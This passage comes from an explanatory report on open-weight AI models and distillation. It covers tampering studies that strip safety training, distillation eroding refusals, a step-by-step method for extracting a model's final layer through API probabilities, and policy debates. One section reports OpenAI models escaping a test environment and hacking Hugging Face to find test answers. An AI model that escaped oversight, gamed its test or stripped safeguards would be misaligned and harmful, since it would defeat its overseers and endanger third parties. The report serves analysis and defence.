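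K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. But the simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the one success shows that K3 could sometimes take over a small, badly protected network once someone had given it initial access. The security company Irregular ran its own tests, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found K3 strong on self-contained hacking tasks. Moonshot has since released the more capable K3.1 Pro, so the July scores probably understate what downloadable models can now do.

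In a small audit, Anzen Research found that some of K3's apparent refusals came from a filter run by the company hosting the model. That filter doesn't come with the downloaded weights, so testing an open model through a hosted service can make it look safer than it is.

### Removing the safeguards

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on removing safeguards. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had hardened. A grader scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly they complied. For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised this score above 0.74 while the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The 21 models were small, with at most about eight billion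 weights each, but the researchers also tested models with 32 and 70 billion.

Few people would need to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because altered versions are easy to find. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models with their safeguards deliberately removed. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, tested such models in a pilot study of terrorist misuse and found almost no guardrails left.

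A developer can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the training data. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences, because further training cannot reactivate something the model never learned. They acknowledge that a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises a more basic doubt by re-examining a well-known result in favour of filtering. It reports that a model trained on unfiltered data resisted tampering about as well as the filtered one after a change only to its parameterization, the way its calculations are expressed as adjustable numbers. The filtered model's resistance may therefore have had little to do with the missing knowledge.

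Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards of closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using as few as ten training examples and spending less than $0.20. The paper concludes that restricting open weights misses the real problem, which is fine-tuning. This is a fair criticism of rules that treat every closed model as safe. But OpenAI can inspect and refuse the examples customers submit, or shut down the service, which the publisher of an open model cannot do.

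### Whether distilled models keep the teacher's safeguards

Anthropic says that safeguards don't carry over from its models to copies made by distillation. This is to be expected, because a laboratory that wants coding ability collects good answers to coding questions, and those contain few examples of refusing to help with a weapon. Any caution in the copy must therefore come mostly from its own developer.

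Distillation can also make a student model less cautious. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that students trained on a teacher's answers to harmless tasks became better at those tasks but more willing to comply with harmful requests. The format of the training prompts made this problem worse. The experiments trained only a small set of added weights and used automated graders, so it is uncertain how large the effect would be in a full-scale distillation campaign.

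Deliberately copying a model's caution is also difficult. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in several languages. They then trained three small open models, from Meta, Google and Alibaba, on its refusals. All three became easier to trick into giving harmful answers, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Removing the more nuanced, borderline refusals from the training data reduced this effect and sometimes reversed it, but the models still got worse at mathematics. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained weaker models on a stronger model's reasoning about safety and still found a gap between them and the stronger model.

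These studies support Anthropic's claim for small models, but they don't show that distilled models are more dangerous than others. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards, whether or not the data came from another model. A safety regulator would learn more from testing the finished model than from investigating the model it was distilled from.

Distillation might make a model less dangerous in some respects. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain K3's weak results on cyberattacks. If the teacher model refuses to demonstrate an attack, the student model can't learn the attack from it. Nobody has tested this for K3, though it fits Anthropic's report that Fable's safeguards spoiled Zhipu's attempt to collect cyber skills.

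### How much danger one more release adds

Many defenders of open weights accept that safeguards are easy to remove but doubt that another release makes much difference if attackers can already get the same help from a model that is free to download. OpenAI applied this reasoning before releasing its open model gpt-oss in 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, it trained the model to carry out malicious tasks, compared the result with existing models, and concluded that the release would not be substantially more dangerous. DeepSeek and Alibaba soon published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

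The comparison has a weakness, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every new model made a serious attack 5% more likely than the last one did, and everyone considered that increase acceptable. After ten releases the risk would have risen by 63%. Tse and colleagues warn of this effect and want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each model.

The marginal danger of an open model also depends on which existing models it is compared with. A closed model that can plan an attack but usually refuses is not equivalent to an open one that agrees. Still, K3's July results suggest that the marginal danger was limited then, at least for attacks on well-defended targets. Mishcon de Reya argues that the case for restriction becomes much stronger once models consistently outperform human experts at hacking. The firm also doubts that restriction would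 stop a state or anyone else who could train or steal a model, so it would mainly affect less capable attackers.

### Defenders and the Hugging Face case

Defenders also use open models. The standard example became an incident in July 2026, when Hugging Face found that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems through a malicious dataset, stolen credentials and spread to several groups of servers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions with leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, without having to send the attack data or stolen passwords outside the company.

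The central claim is therefore well supported, but some accounts overstate it. Soni and Singh, writing for Reuters, described the use of a Chinese model "to rein in a rogue agent". Hugging Face itself credited GLM-5.2 only with the forensic analysis, not with stopping the intruder. The company also didn't name the models that had failed, but Open Source For You (2026) identifies them as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

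On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI admitted that the attack had come from its own systems, as Willison (2026) recounts. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Mishcon de Reya notes that OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test. The attack happened even though the models' weights were secret, and the safeguards on commercial models hindered only Hugging Face.

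The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders need a capable model they can run themselves. It is weaker evidence against testing, since a government could test GLM-5.2 and still allow it. The hard part is deciding what counts as failing. A week before the disclosure, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 never refused to work on attacks and called this a weakness, but Hugging Face found the model useful because it was similarly permissive. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

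Closed providers can offer vetted defenders a less restricted version, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to such a programme after the breach. These programmes help only defenders who are approved before an attack and are willing to send the evidence to an outside company. Amodei answers the wider argument by pointing to biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years even in the best case. Open models could therefore help defenders more than attackers in computer security but do the reverse in biology.

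### The European Union's threshold

The EU AI Act already treats most open models leniently and the most powerful ones much like closed models. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must give regulators technical documentation on request, provide information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, along with information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model freely. These developers must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary, but those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there.

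The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk" under the Act. A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though its developer can argue that it is an exception. The developer of a model with systemic risk must meet all the ordinary duties, whether or not the weights are open. It must also test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice recognises that developers can't easily monitor open models, and emphasises safeguards before release and clear warnings to those who build on the models.

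Kimi K3 probably crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. It uses about 104 billion of its weights for each token, and by a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active weight per token. Its training would therefore reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a large model. Even if Kimi K3 is below the threshold, the restrictions in its licence might disqualify it from the exemption.

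The number of calculations used to train a model is easy to check before the model is tested, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Distillation makes it less reliable, because a student model can gain abilities that its teacher needed far more computing to acquire. The European Commission can designate a model below its computing threshold after considering other evidence, such as test results and number of users. Amodei's June proposal also relies on a computing threshold, although he says distillation uses computing much more efficiently than training from scratch. Without a similar power to add models, his threshold could miss some of the distilled models that worry him.

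## The case for leaving open-weight models and distillation free

Most defenders of open weights accept that people can misuse a published model. They object to restrictions because these would mainly burden honest users and leave a few closed providers in control of a technology that almost every business may need. Most also want distillation to stay legal, since open developers depend on it.

### The letter of July 2026

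Their best-known statement is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, eight days after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and two days after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Its 25 initial signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir; model developers such as Mistral and Reflection; the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator; and Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, noted that the signatories did not mention China or Moonshot.

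Open-source software now supports most of the internet, and the signatories want AI to spread in the same way. A start-up or university can build on an open model without training one from scratch or paying top prices for routine work. Many companies can adapt and sell the same model, so they compete on price, as do the suppliers of the chips, cloud services and applications around it. Customers can keep their data, adapt the model to their needs, run it wherever they like, and change suppliers without losing what they have built.

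On security, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and if everyone relies on a handful of them, one failure affects everyone. Open models let many more people look for weaknesses and work on safeguards.

The comparison with open-source software is weaker for safety than for cost. When someone finds a flaw in open-source code, users install the fix, but an attacker will keep the unsafe version of a model. Openness does help researchers. Hossain and colleagues, for instance, ran their tampering tests on models they could download and alter.

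The signatories then ask policymakers "not to conflate legitimate model-development techniques with misappropriation". They describe distillation as a common way to improve and check models, and part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, but want narrow legal and commercial remedies. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) called the support for distillation the only surprising part of the letter.

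The word "unlawful" could include or exclude the university group that pays for its account in its own name but breaks the provider's terms by training on the answers. This ambiguity allowed companies with very different views to sign.

OpenAI was one of them, although on 22 July Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed it among the opponents of open models. Four days later, IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026) counted 50 signatories, including OpenAI and Google. Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had not yet signed but did so soon afterwards. The later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Anthropic was not among them, and Amodei published his own statement instead.

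### Distillation and its name

Lambert's essay *The distillation panic* had made the case for distillation in more detail in May. It appeared in his newsletter Interconnects, which later signed the letter. He thinks "distillation attack" is a horrible term. He writes that some Chinese laboratories do abuse APIs, and that stopping them matters for the American lead. But the abuse consists of hacking, using false identities or tricking a model into revealing reasoning that its developer meant to hide, and he would call this jailbreaking or abuse. If people call it distillation, he argues, legislators who don't know the field may come to see an ordinary training method as close to a crime. He saw a similar confusion when people shortened both "open source" and "open-weight" to "open", and few could still tell them apart.

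Lambert complains that Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation leaves out the hacking and false identities. That is true of the paragraph he quotes, but Anthropic described the fraudulent accounts at length elsewhere in the same publication. Political events better support his worry about the term. By May, a House committee had approved a bill, and members of Congress were questioning American companies that build on Chinese models.

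He expects the resulting rules to hurt universities and small Western companies instead of the Chinese companies that abuse APIs. Those companies will probably continue whatever the US government does, just as Chinese makers of image and video models have used copyrighted material that no American company would risk using. A university or a small Western company will take legal advice and stop distilling. It may also lose the Chinese open models it builds on, and by the time American replacements are ready, many researchers will have moved to closed platforms or other subjects.

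His own examples show how far a broad rule could reach. It would cover OLMo, which learned from both open and closed models. Nvidia's Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and if those learned from Claude, a rule that included indirect distillation would cover Nvidia too. Axios reports that advocates of open models fear that treating distillation as theft of intellectual property could in practice restrict even models developed independently. A small developer might struggle to prove it had worked independently, since the web pages everyone trains on now contain plenty of text written by GPT and Claude.

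The prediction about who would suffer is plausible but untested. Lambert knew of only one prominent case, before the recent Chinese ones, in which a provider had restricted a company's accounts for distilling, so existing terms of service have evidently done researchers little harm. The danger he describes would come from new laws. Chinese labs might also care more about sanctions that deprived them of cloud hosts and customers than about another round of closed accounts.

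Musk's admission that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's technology is the best-known evidence that American companies distil their rivals' models. He made it on 30 April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Interconnects, he first said that AI companies generally distil one another's models, and answered directly only when OpenAI's lawyer pressed him. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called the admission perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial up to then. TechRound, citing Reuters, reports that he also said it is "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI".

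Musk had an incentive to make the practice sound normal. Validating a model can also just mean having another model check its answers, which is less significant than training on those answers. His testimony doesn't establish how much xAI took or how it got access. But the admission was awkward for his own company, so there is little reason to doubt the basic fact. Lambert thinks most smaller start-ups and research groups have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. If he is right, a law against distillation would put much of the American industry in violation, and enforcing it only against Chinese companies would be a form of trade policy.

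### An American right to distil

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, would go further. Asked in September 2026 what regulators should do about Chinese distillation, he said "I would do nothing" and suggested an "American distillation regime". Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) collects his remarks from CNBC and TechCrunch. Tan wants smaller American laboratories to be free to train open models on the outputs of the leading closed ones, provided they pay for access and don't use stolen credentials.

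His first reason is that providers overreach when they dictate what customers do with answers they have paid for. His second is that the closed laboratories trained on as much human writing as they could collect, without asking the writers, so access to the result should be more of a public good. Mike Masnick makes the same comparison in a July post under Techdirt's *distillation* tag. He regards both training on books and training on a model's answers as learning, not theft, and recalls that Anthropic had to pay authors a large settlement over its library of pirated books.

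The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it only partly supports Tan's position. Claude's customers have accepted terms that forbid building a competitor, whereas authors whose books ended up in a training set had not agreed to anything. That difference remains even if the terms are unreasonable.

Tan's proposals are also hard to reconcile. If the government did nothing, the terms of service would remain, and an American laboratory that respected them would be worse off than a Chinese one that did not. To permit distillation openly, the government would have to override those contracts or persuade providers to change them. Tan also wants frontier models to keep a price premium large enough to support their developers, and admits that balancing this with open access is "a tightrope". He doesn't explain how a regulator would preserve the premium once anyone could legally copy the models' capabilities.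 He most fears that a single company with the best researchers and the most capital will come to dominate the technology.

### Why businesses want open models

The online shop with thousands of emails to sort has a simple reason to prefer an open model. Forkast gives the price of DeepSeek V4 Flash as $0.14 per million tokens of input and $0.28 per million of output, against $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. Suppose the shop receives a million emails a year, each about 500 tokens long, and the model answers each with a ten-token label. Fable would cost about $5,500 a year and V4 Flash about $73. (Forkast puts the gap in output prices at 57 times, but its own figures make it nearly 180.)

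This comparison overstates the open model's price advantage, because few people would use Anthropic's most expensive general model to sort emails, and closed providers sell cheaper ones. The cost of finishing a task also matters more than the price per token, and a cheap model may need several attempts at a hard programming job, or fail. Still, open weights put pressure on prices, since any cloud company can download the model and offer it for less.

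Open models have advantages besides price. The hospital from earlier may not be allowed, or may not want, to send patients' letters to an outside company. A firm that depends on a closed model can also lose access overnight. Techdirt recounts that this happened to users of Fable 5 in June 2026, when action by the US government made the model unavailable for a time. Nobody can withdraw an open model that the hospital runs on its own machines. A business that rents an open model from a cloud company has less protection, but if the host closes its account, the business can take the same weights and its own fine-tuning elsewhere. With a closed model, the fine-tuned version usually stays with the provider.

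Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* argues that if the world depends on a handful of models, a few companies will decide what others may build and which requests to refuse. Hugging Face faced a small example of this in July, when hosted models refused to analyse the attack on its servers.

Developers have acted on these reasons. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, models of Chinese origin rose from under 2% of tokens in late 2024 to more than 50% by June 2026, according to Forkast. *America's Open-Model Paradox* (Meyer and Buhler, 2026), written for the investor Sequoia Capital, cites a report that Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Meyer and Buhler believe that most American AI start-ups use Chinese open weights somewhere. They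 also say that Western laboratories now use Chinese models as teachers, and give Thinking Machines' Inkling as an example.

These figures describe people who already shop around or adapt models. A company that buys directly from OpenAI doesn't appear in OpenRouter's count, and token share is a poor measure of revenue because one token can cost a hundred times as much as another. Still, the figures show that restricting Chinese open models would now disrupt a great deal of ordinary work. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) concludes from this that countries will compete over who supplies the platform on which others build as well as over who has the best model. Ramaswamy and Perault work for Andreessen Horowitz, which signed the July letter.

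There are more American alternatives than when Lambert wrote in May. In July, Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines had just released its first model, with open weights, while Reflection AI, valued at $25 billion, had not released anything yet. In December, Lambert (2026) discussed the newest releases in *Podcast #21*, including Amazon's Ergo and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small.

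### Countries without large computers

Most countries cannot train a leading model. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a 2024 study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries. In 30 of those countries, the data centres offered the specialised chips that AI uses. China and the United States together had 49 cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. Computing power is even more concentrated, with about three-quarters of the capacity of the world's AI clusters in the United States and roughly 15% in China.

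A ministry in a country with none of this can send its citizens' data to a foreign provider, or download a small open model and run it on ordinary servers. Gomes argues that if governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, the ministry becomes more dependent on foreign companies, and other users turn to informal channels or to suppliers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI. As evidence that people evade bans, he cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. That survey concerned office workers and chatbots, so it is weak evidence of how governments would behave.

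The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024, but Gomes argues that this is only the cost of using a model somebody else has trained. Training remains concentrated, and lower prices do not end a country's dependence on foreign APIs.

His argument is strongest for small models. A country without AI chips couldn't run Kimi K3 even if the weights stayed free, so a testing rule for only the largest models would directly take little away from that country. The country could still lose something indirectly, because developers often make small models by distilling large ones.

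Gomes, too, wants openness to come with controls. He accepts that open weights cannot give a country independence without also letting anyone remove the safeguards. He proposes building checks into the chips that run models, which he admits would raise questions about civil liberties.

### Who profits from openness

Many of the letter's signatories make money when open models spread. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes their interests. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs a model, and plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models and the developers around them. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder but also rents out computers for open models, so it profits from both. Meta has long used free models to weaken rivals that charge for theirs. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator fund start-ups that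 cannot afford to train a large model.

吕 explained the absence of OpenAI and Anthropic in the same way. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations that depend on customers paying high prices for closed models. The article appeared on 25 July, and OpenAI had signed the letter by the next day. Its signature is weak evidence that it changed its position, since the letter doesn't commit signatories to anything and OpenAI had already published open-weight models. But it does suggest that commercial interest is a poor predictor of which companies will sign such letters.

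The signatories' interests are a good reason to check their claims, just as Anthropic's interest is a reason to check its accusations. But those interests don't increase the shop's bill. They also help to explain who pays for open models. Closed developers can charge for every query, while Axios calls the path to earning money from open models "rockier". A chipmaker that gives models away to sell chips is one of the few funders with enough money to keep the best open models close to the closed ones.

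### Whether anyone would still pay for the frontier

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, raises a more serious objection. He calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the next frontier model. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $200 million a month above its running costs until a free equivalent appears, and nothing after that. It would earn $1.8 billion with a nine-month lead but only $600 million with a three-month lead, so nobody who expected the shorter lead would build it.

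Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, offers the fullest reply. Stout argues that customers who value the most advanced abilities will keep paying for them, and that if a free substitute satisfies them, the premium wasn't worth its price. Ball therefore cannot claim both that the frontier is valuable and that open weights will destroy the investment needed to reach it. Stout compares open models to Linux, the free operating system that copied much of what Windows did and became the basis for Android and much of cloud computing. Money moved to the products built on top of Linux. Foundation Capital likewise expects the leading laboratories to stay powerful, but to earn their premium through better products instead of scarcity.

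Stout's dilemma is weaker than it looks because it doesn't account for timing. Customers may value a new model highly but pay for it only during the few months before a copy arrives. Linux is also an imperfect comparison, because volunteers and companies could build it gradually, while a frontier model needs an enormous sum before it earns anything.

The evidence on investment so far favours Stout. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) cites PitchBook's figure that OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026. By then, strong open models had been available for well over a year, and investors knew about the distillation. But they invested before Kimi K3 was released, which rattled investors, and Axios reports that easy returns have since looked less certain. If the lag keeps shrinking,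 the first half of 2026 may be a poor guide to future investment.

Not everyone would object to slower investment. Four days after the letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help develop ways to deliberately pace the most advanced work, as Willison recounts. They wanted an international effort to control the pace, which is different from a slowdown caused by a competitor giving the product away, but people who share their concern will not see slower development as bad in itself.

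Open developers have their own reason to care about the objection, because distillation depends on a teacher model. Lambert relays investor Kevin Xu's argument that this dependence may even benefit the American companies. On Xu's view, a laboratory that relies on distillation never learns the techniques it would need to take the lead. Cutting it off might force it to learn them, which would give the United States a short-term advantage but help create a stronger rival.

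Stout would leave the defence mainly to the providers, who can prevent extraction most cheaply because they see new accounts, payments and query patterns long before a regulator can. If Washington restricted open models instead, it would shield closed providers from the results of their own poor security and give them less reason to improve it. But according to Chhabra, Anthropic was already closing millions of accounts every week, so a lack of motivation can hardly be the main reason the extraction continued.

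## What querying a model can take, and how much it helps a competitor

A competitor can try to copy a closed model through its answers by calculating the model's weights or by training its own model on the answers. The first method has yielded very little. It is much harder to say how much the second helps, but the case for sanctions and the fear that nobody will fund the next frontier model both depend on the size of that benefit.

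### Calculating weights from answers

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. The scores come from the last layer of weights:

z = W · g

Here g is a list of h numbers that represents the text so far, and h is the model's width. W is the final layer, a table of weights with h columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by g gives z, the list of scores. Meta's LLaMA 7B has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

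Because all the scores come from only h numbers, they can't vary freely. In a toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of five, every list of five scores is a mixture of the same two columns of W. Once an attacker has two lists that aren't multiples of each other, every later list can be written as a weighted sum of those two. In a real model, this takes about h lists. An attacker can therefore find the width by sending more than h random prompts, collecting the scores, and counting how many of the lists are independent. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the count stopped rising at 2,048, the model's true width. The same lists also gave them the final layer, but with its columns mixed together in an unknown way.

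Commercial APIs did not return the whole list of scores, but OpenAI's returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to keep a word out of the answers. The researchers raised the scores of four tokens at a time, enough to put them in the top five with a reference token, then subtracted the amount they had added. By repeating this across the vocabulary, they recovered the full list.

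This is how they obtained the final layers of ada and babbage for under $20. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found the width for about $200 and $800. They did not extract the final layer of either version, but estimated that doing so would cost about ten times as much. They also saw no obvious way to extract earlier layers, because those layers don't reduce to a single multiplication. In LLaMA 7B, the final layer holds about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the model.

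That was in early 2024, and the method no longer works on most commercial models. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, report that most providers have stopped customers from adjusting scores and now show only the probability of the token the model chose. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) gives the usual maximum as 20 probabilities per token. Without adjustable scores, the original attack fails whether a provider shows one probability or 20. Providers can also block the attack by adding random noise to the scores. In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), one way of doing this defeated every attempt to find the width of Mistral 7B.

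Ellis and colleagues then showed that a patient attacker can still learn a model's approximate dimensions. They wrote prompts from odd mixtures of scripts, emoji and Braille, so that almost any token might come next. They sampled until the same tokens had appeared after many different prompts, and estimated the model's width from those tokens' probabilities. They estimated its depth and total size from the time it took to start answering. On 32 open models whose dimensions were public, their width estimates were off by 23% on average. For models with over three billion weights, their estimates of depth and size were off by about 53%.

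The method recovers no weights and needs more than 200 billion tokens. At Claude Fable 5's prices, those tokens would cost between $2 million and $10 million, assuming the API returned the necessary probabilities. A competitor could use the result to guess how much a rival spends on running its model, but not to build a model.

### From probabilities to written answers

Distillation began as a way to use a teacher's probabilities. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google wanted to compress a group of models into one. According to Quanta Magazine, they thought it was a weakness that machine learning at the time treated all wrong answers as equally bad. Suppose the online shop receives an email asking where a parcel is and threatening to demand a refund on Friday. The right label is "late parcel", but "refund" is a more sensible mistake than "complaint". A large model's probabilities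 contain information about which mistakes are more sensible, which a bare label lacks.

The classic method trains the student to match those probabilities:

pᵢ(τ) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ(τ) · log qᵢ(τ)

In the first line, zᵢ is the teacher's score for option i, and pᵢ is the resulting probability. The sum over j runs over all the options, so the probabilities add up to one. The developer chooses the temperature, τ, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. In the second line, qᵢ is the probability the student gives the same option, calculated from the student's own scores at the same temperature. Training reduces the loss, L, which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

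If the teacher scores "late parcel" at 4, "refund" at 2 and "complaint" at 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. A temperature of 2 gives 67%, 24% and 9%, so the student learns more from how the teacher scores the wrong answers. When a language model writes text, the options are all the tokens in its vocabulary, and the developer adds up the loss over every token in the text.

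A distiller who uses a closed model's API gets at most a few of these probabilities, out of perhaps 100,000. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (February 2026) points out that this makes the technical method impossible. RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* therefore distinguishes that method from what people usually mean by distillation today, which uses only the model's written outputs.

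The simplest version of distillation trains the student on pairs of prompts and the teacher's answers. It treats each token in an answer as if the teacher had given it probability 1, so the loss for that token is −log q, where q is the probability the student gives it. The student learns nothing about what else the teacher might have written.

Reasoning traces give the student model more to imitate than answers alone. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, but the trace contains the steps that led to it. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, published after Kimi K3's release, says that answers without their reasoning would be very hard to train on. Providers usually hide the traces, and in July Sokhansanj saw no evidence that distillers were obtaining full ones. Anthropic's September publication weakens that point, because it describes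 Zhipu cleaning up reasoning it had already captured.

The teacher can also grade the student during reinforcement learning, where the student learns from its own attempts and the teacher supplies only the scores. A simple program can check a sum, but only a very capable model could judge CNAS's example of translating an entire codebase into another programming language without losing any features. Lambert doubts that Chinese labs do this on a large scale with the strongest American models, because such grading is messy and would cost too much. Distillers can also use the teacher to remove errors and duplicates from training data obtained elsewhere.

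Developers who control the teacher model can also have it give a probability for each token in an answer the student writes, so the student gets feedback at every step instead of one score at the end. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites a developer's report that this took about a tenth of the chip time of reinforcement learning and gave better results. An outsider would need to get the teacher's probabilities for the student's text. OpenAI's API once returned probabilities for text in the prompt, but according to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI had removed that option by 2024. This kind of distillation, one of the most efficient, is therefore generally unavailable with a closed teacher but easy with an open-weight one, since anyone can calculate the probabilities themselves.

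### What the token counts show

In February, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Claude and three Chinese companies. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion. Pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, might use 20 trillion. That is a rough assumption, but reasonable for a recent model, since *AraReasoner* (2025) gives 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3. The exchanges would then contain 0.16% as many tokens as one pretraining run.

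They look much larger next to the datasets developers use for fine-tuning. RLHF Book is the source for the three published datasets in the table, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the size of the set DeepSeek made with R1. The figures for Claude assume 2,000 tokens per exchange.

| Training material | Prompts or exchanges | Tokens (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | 10 million |
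| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude, February count | 150,000 | 300 million |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 1 million | 500 million |
| R1's outputs for training smaller models (2025) | 800,000 | 4 billion |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 1.2 million | 10 billion |
| All three companies' exchanges with Claude, February count | 16 million | 32 billion |
| Assumed pretraining run | | 20 trillion |

The estimated total depends heavily on the length of each exchange. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for long coding sessions and raises the total to as much as 400 billion tokens. Anthropic later counted 151 million exchanges for Alibaba alone, which would come to about 300 billion tokens even at 2,000 per exchange.

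Even an exact token count would not show how much the companies gained. A grade from a model may be a single number, and a model that cleans documents reads a lot of text to produce a little good training material. The same number of tokens could also come from a well-chosen set of hard problems or from one easy request repeated with small changes.

DeepSeek's case shows that the number of exchanges can be an ambiguous sign of how much they helped. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax but is among China's strongest developers, which suggests that it didn't need much from Claude. In February, Lambert expected the exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. But Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own service, and OpenAI had also accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. Even a small dataset can matter.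 Samples from R1 greatly improved several small models, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were almost a fifth as many as those samples.

### Experiments with and without a teacher

Early experiments made imitation look more effective than it was. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations that people had posted online. In blind comparisons, human raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

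On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the imitators did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and the raters often missed the errors. Narrow imitation worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of one test, and training on these brought an imitator close to ChatGPT's score on that test. The researchers concluded that a better base model helps far more than additional imitation.

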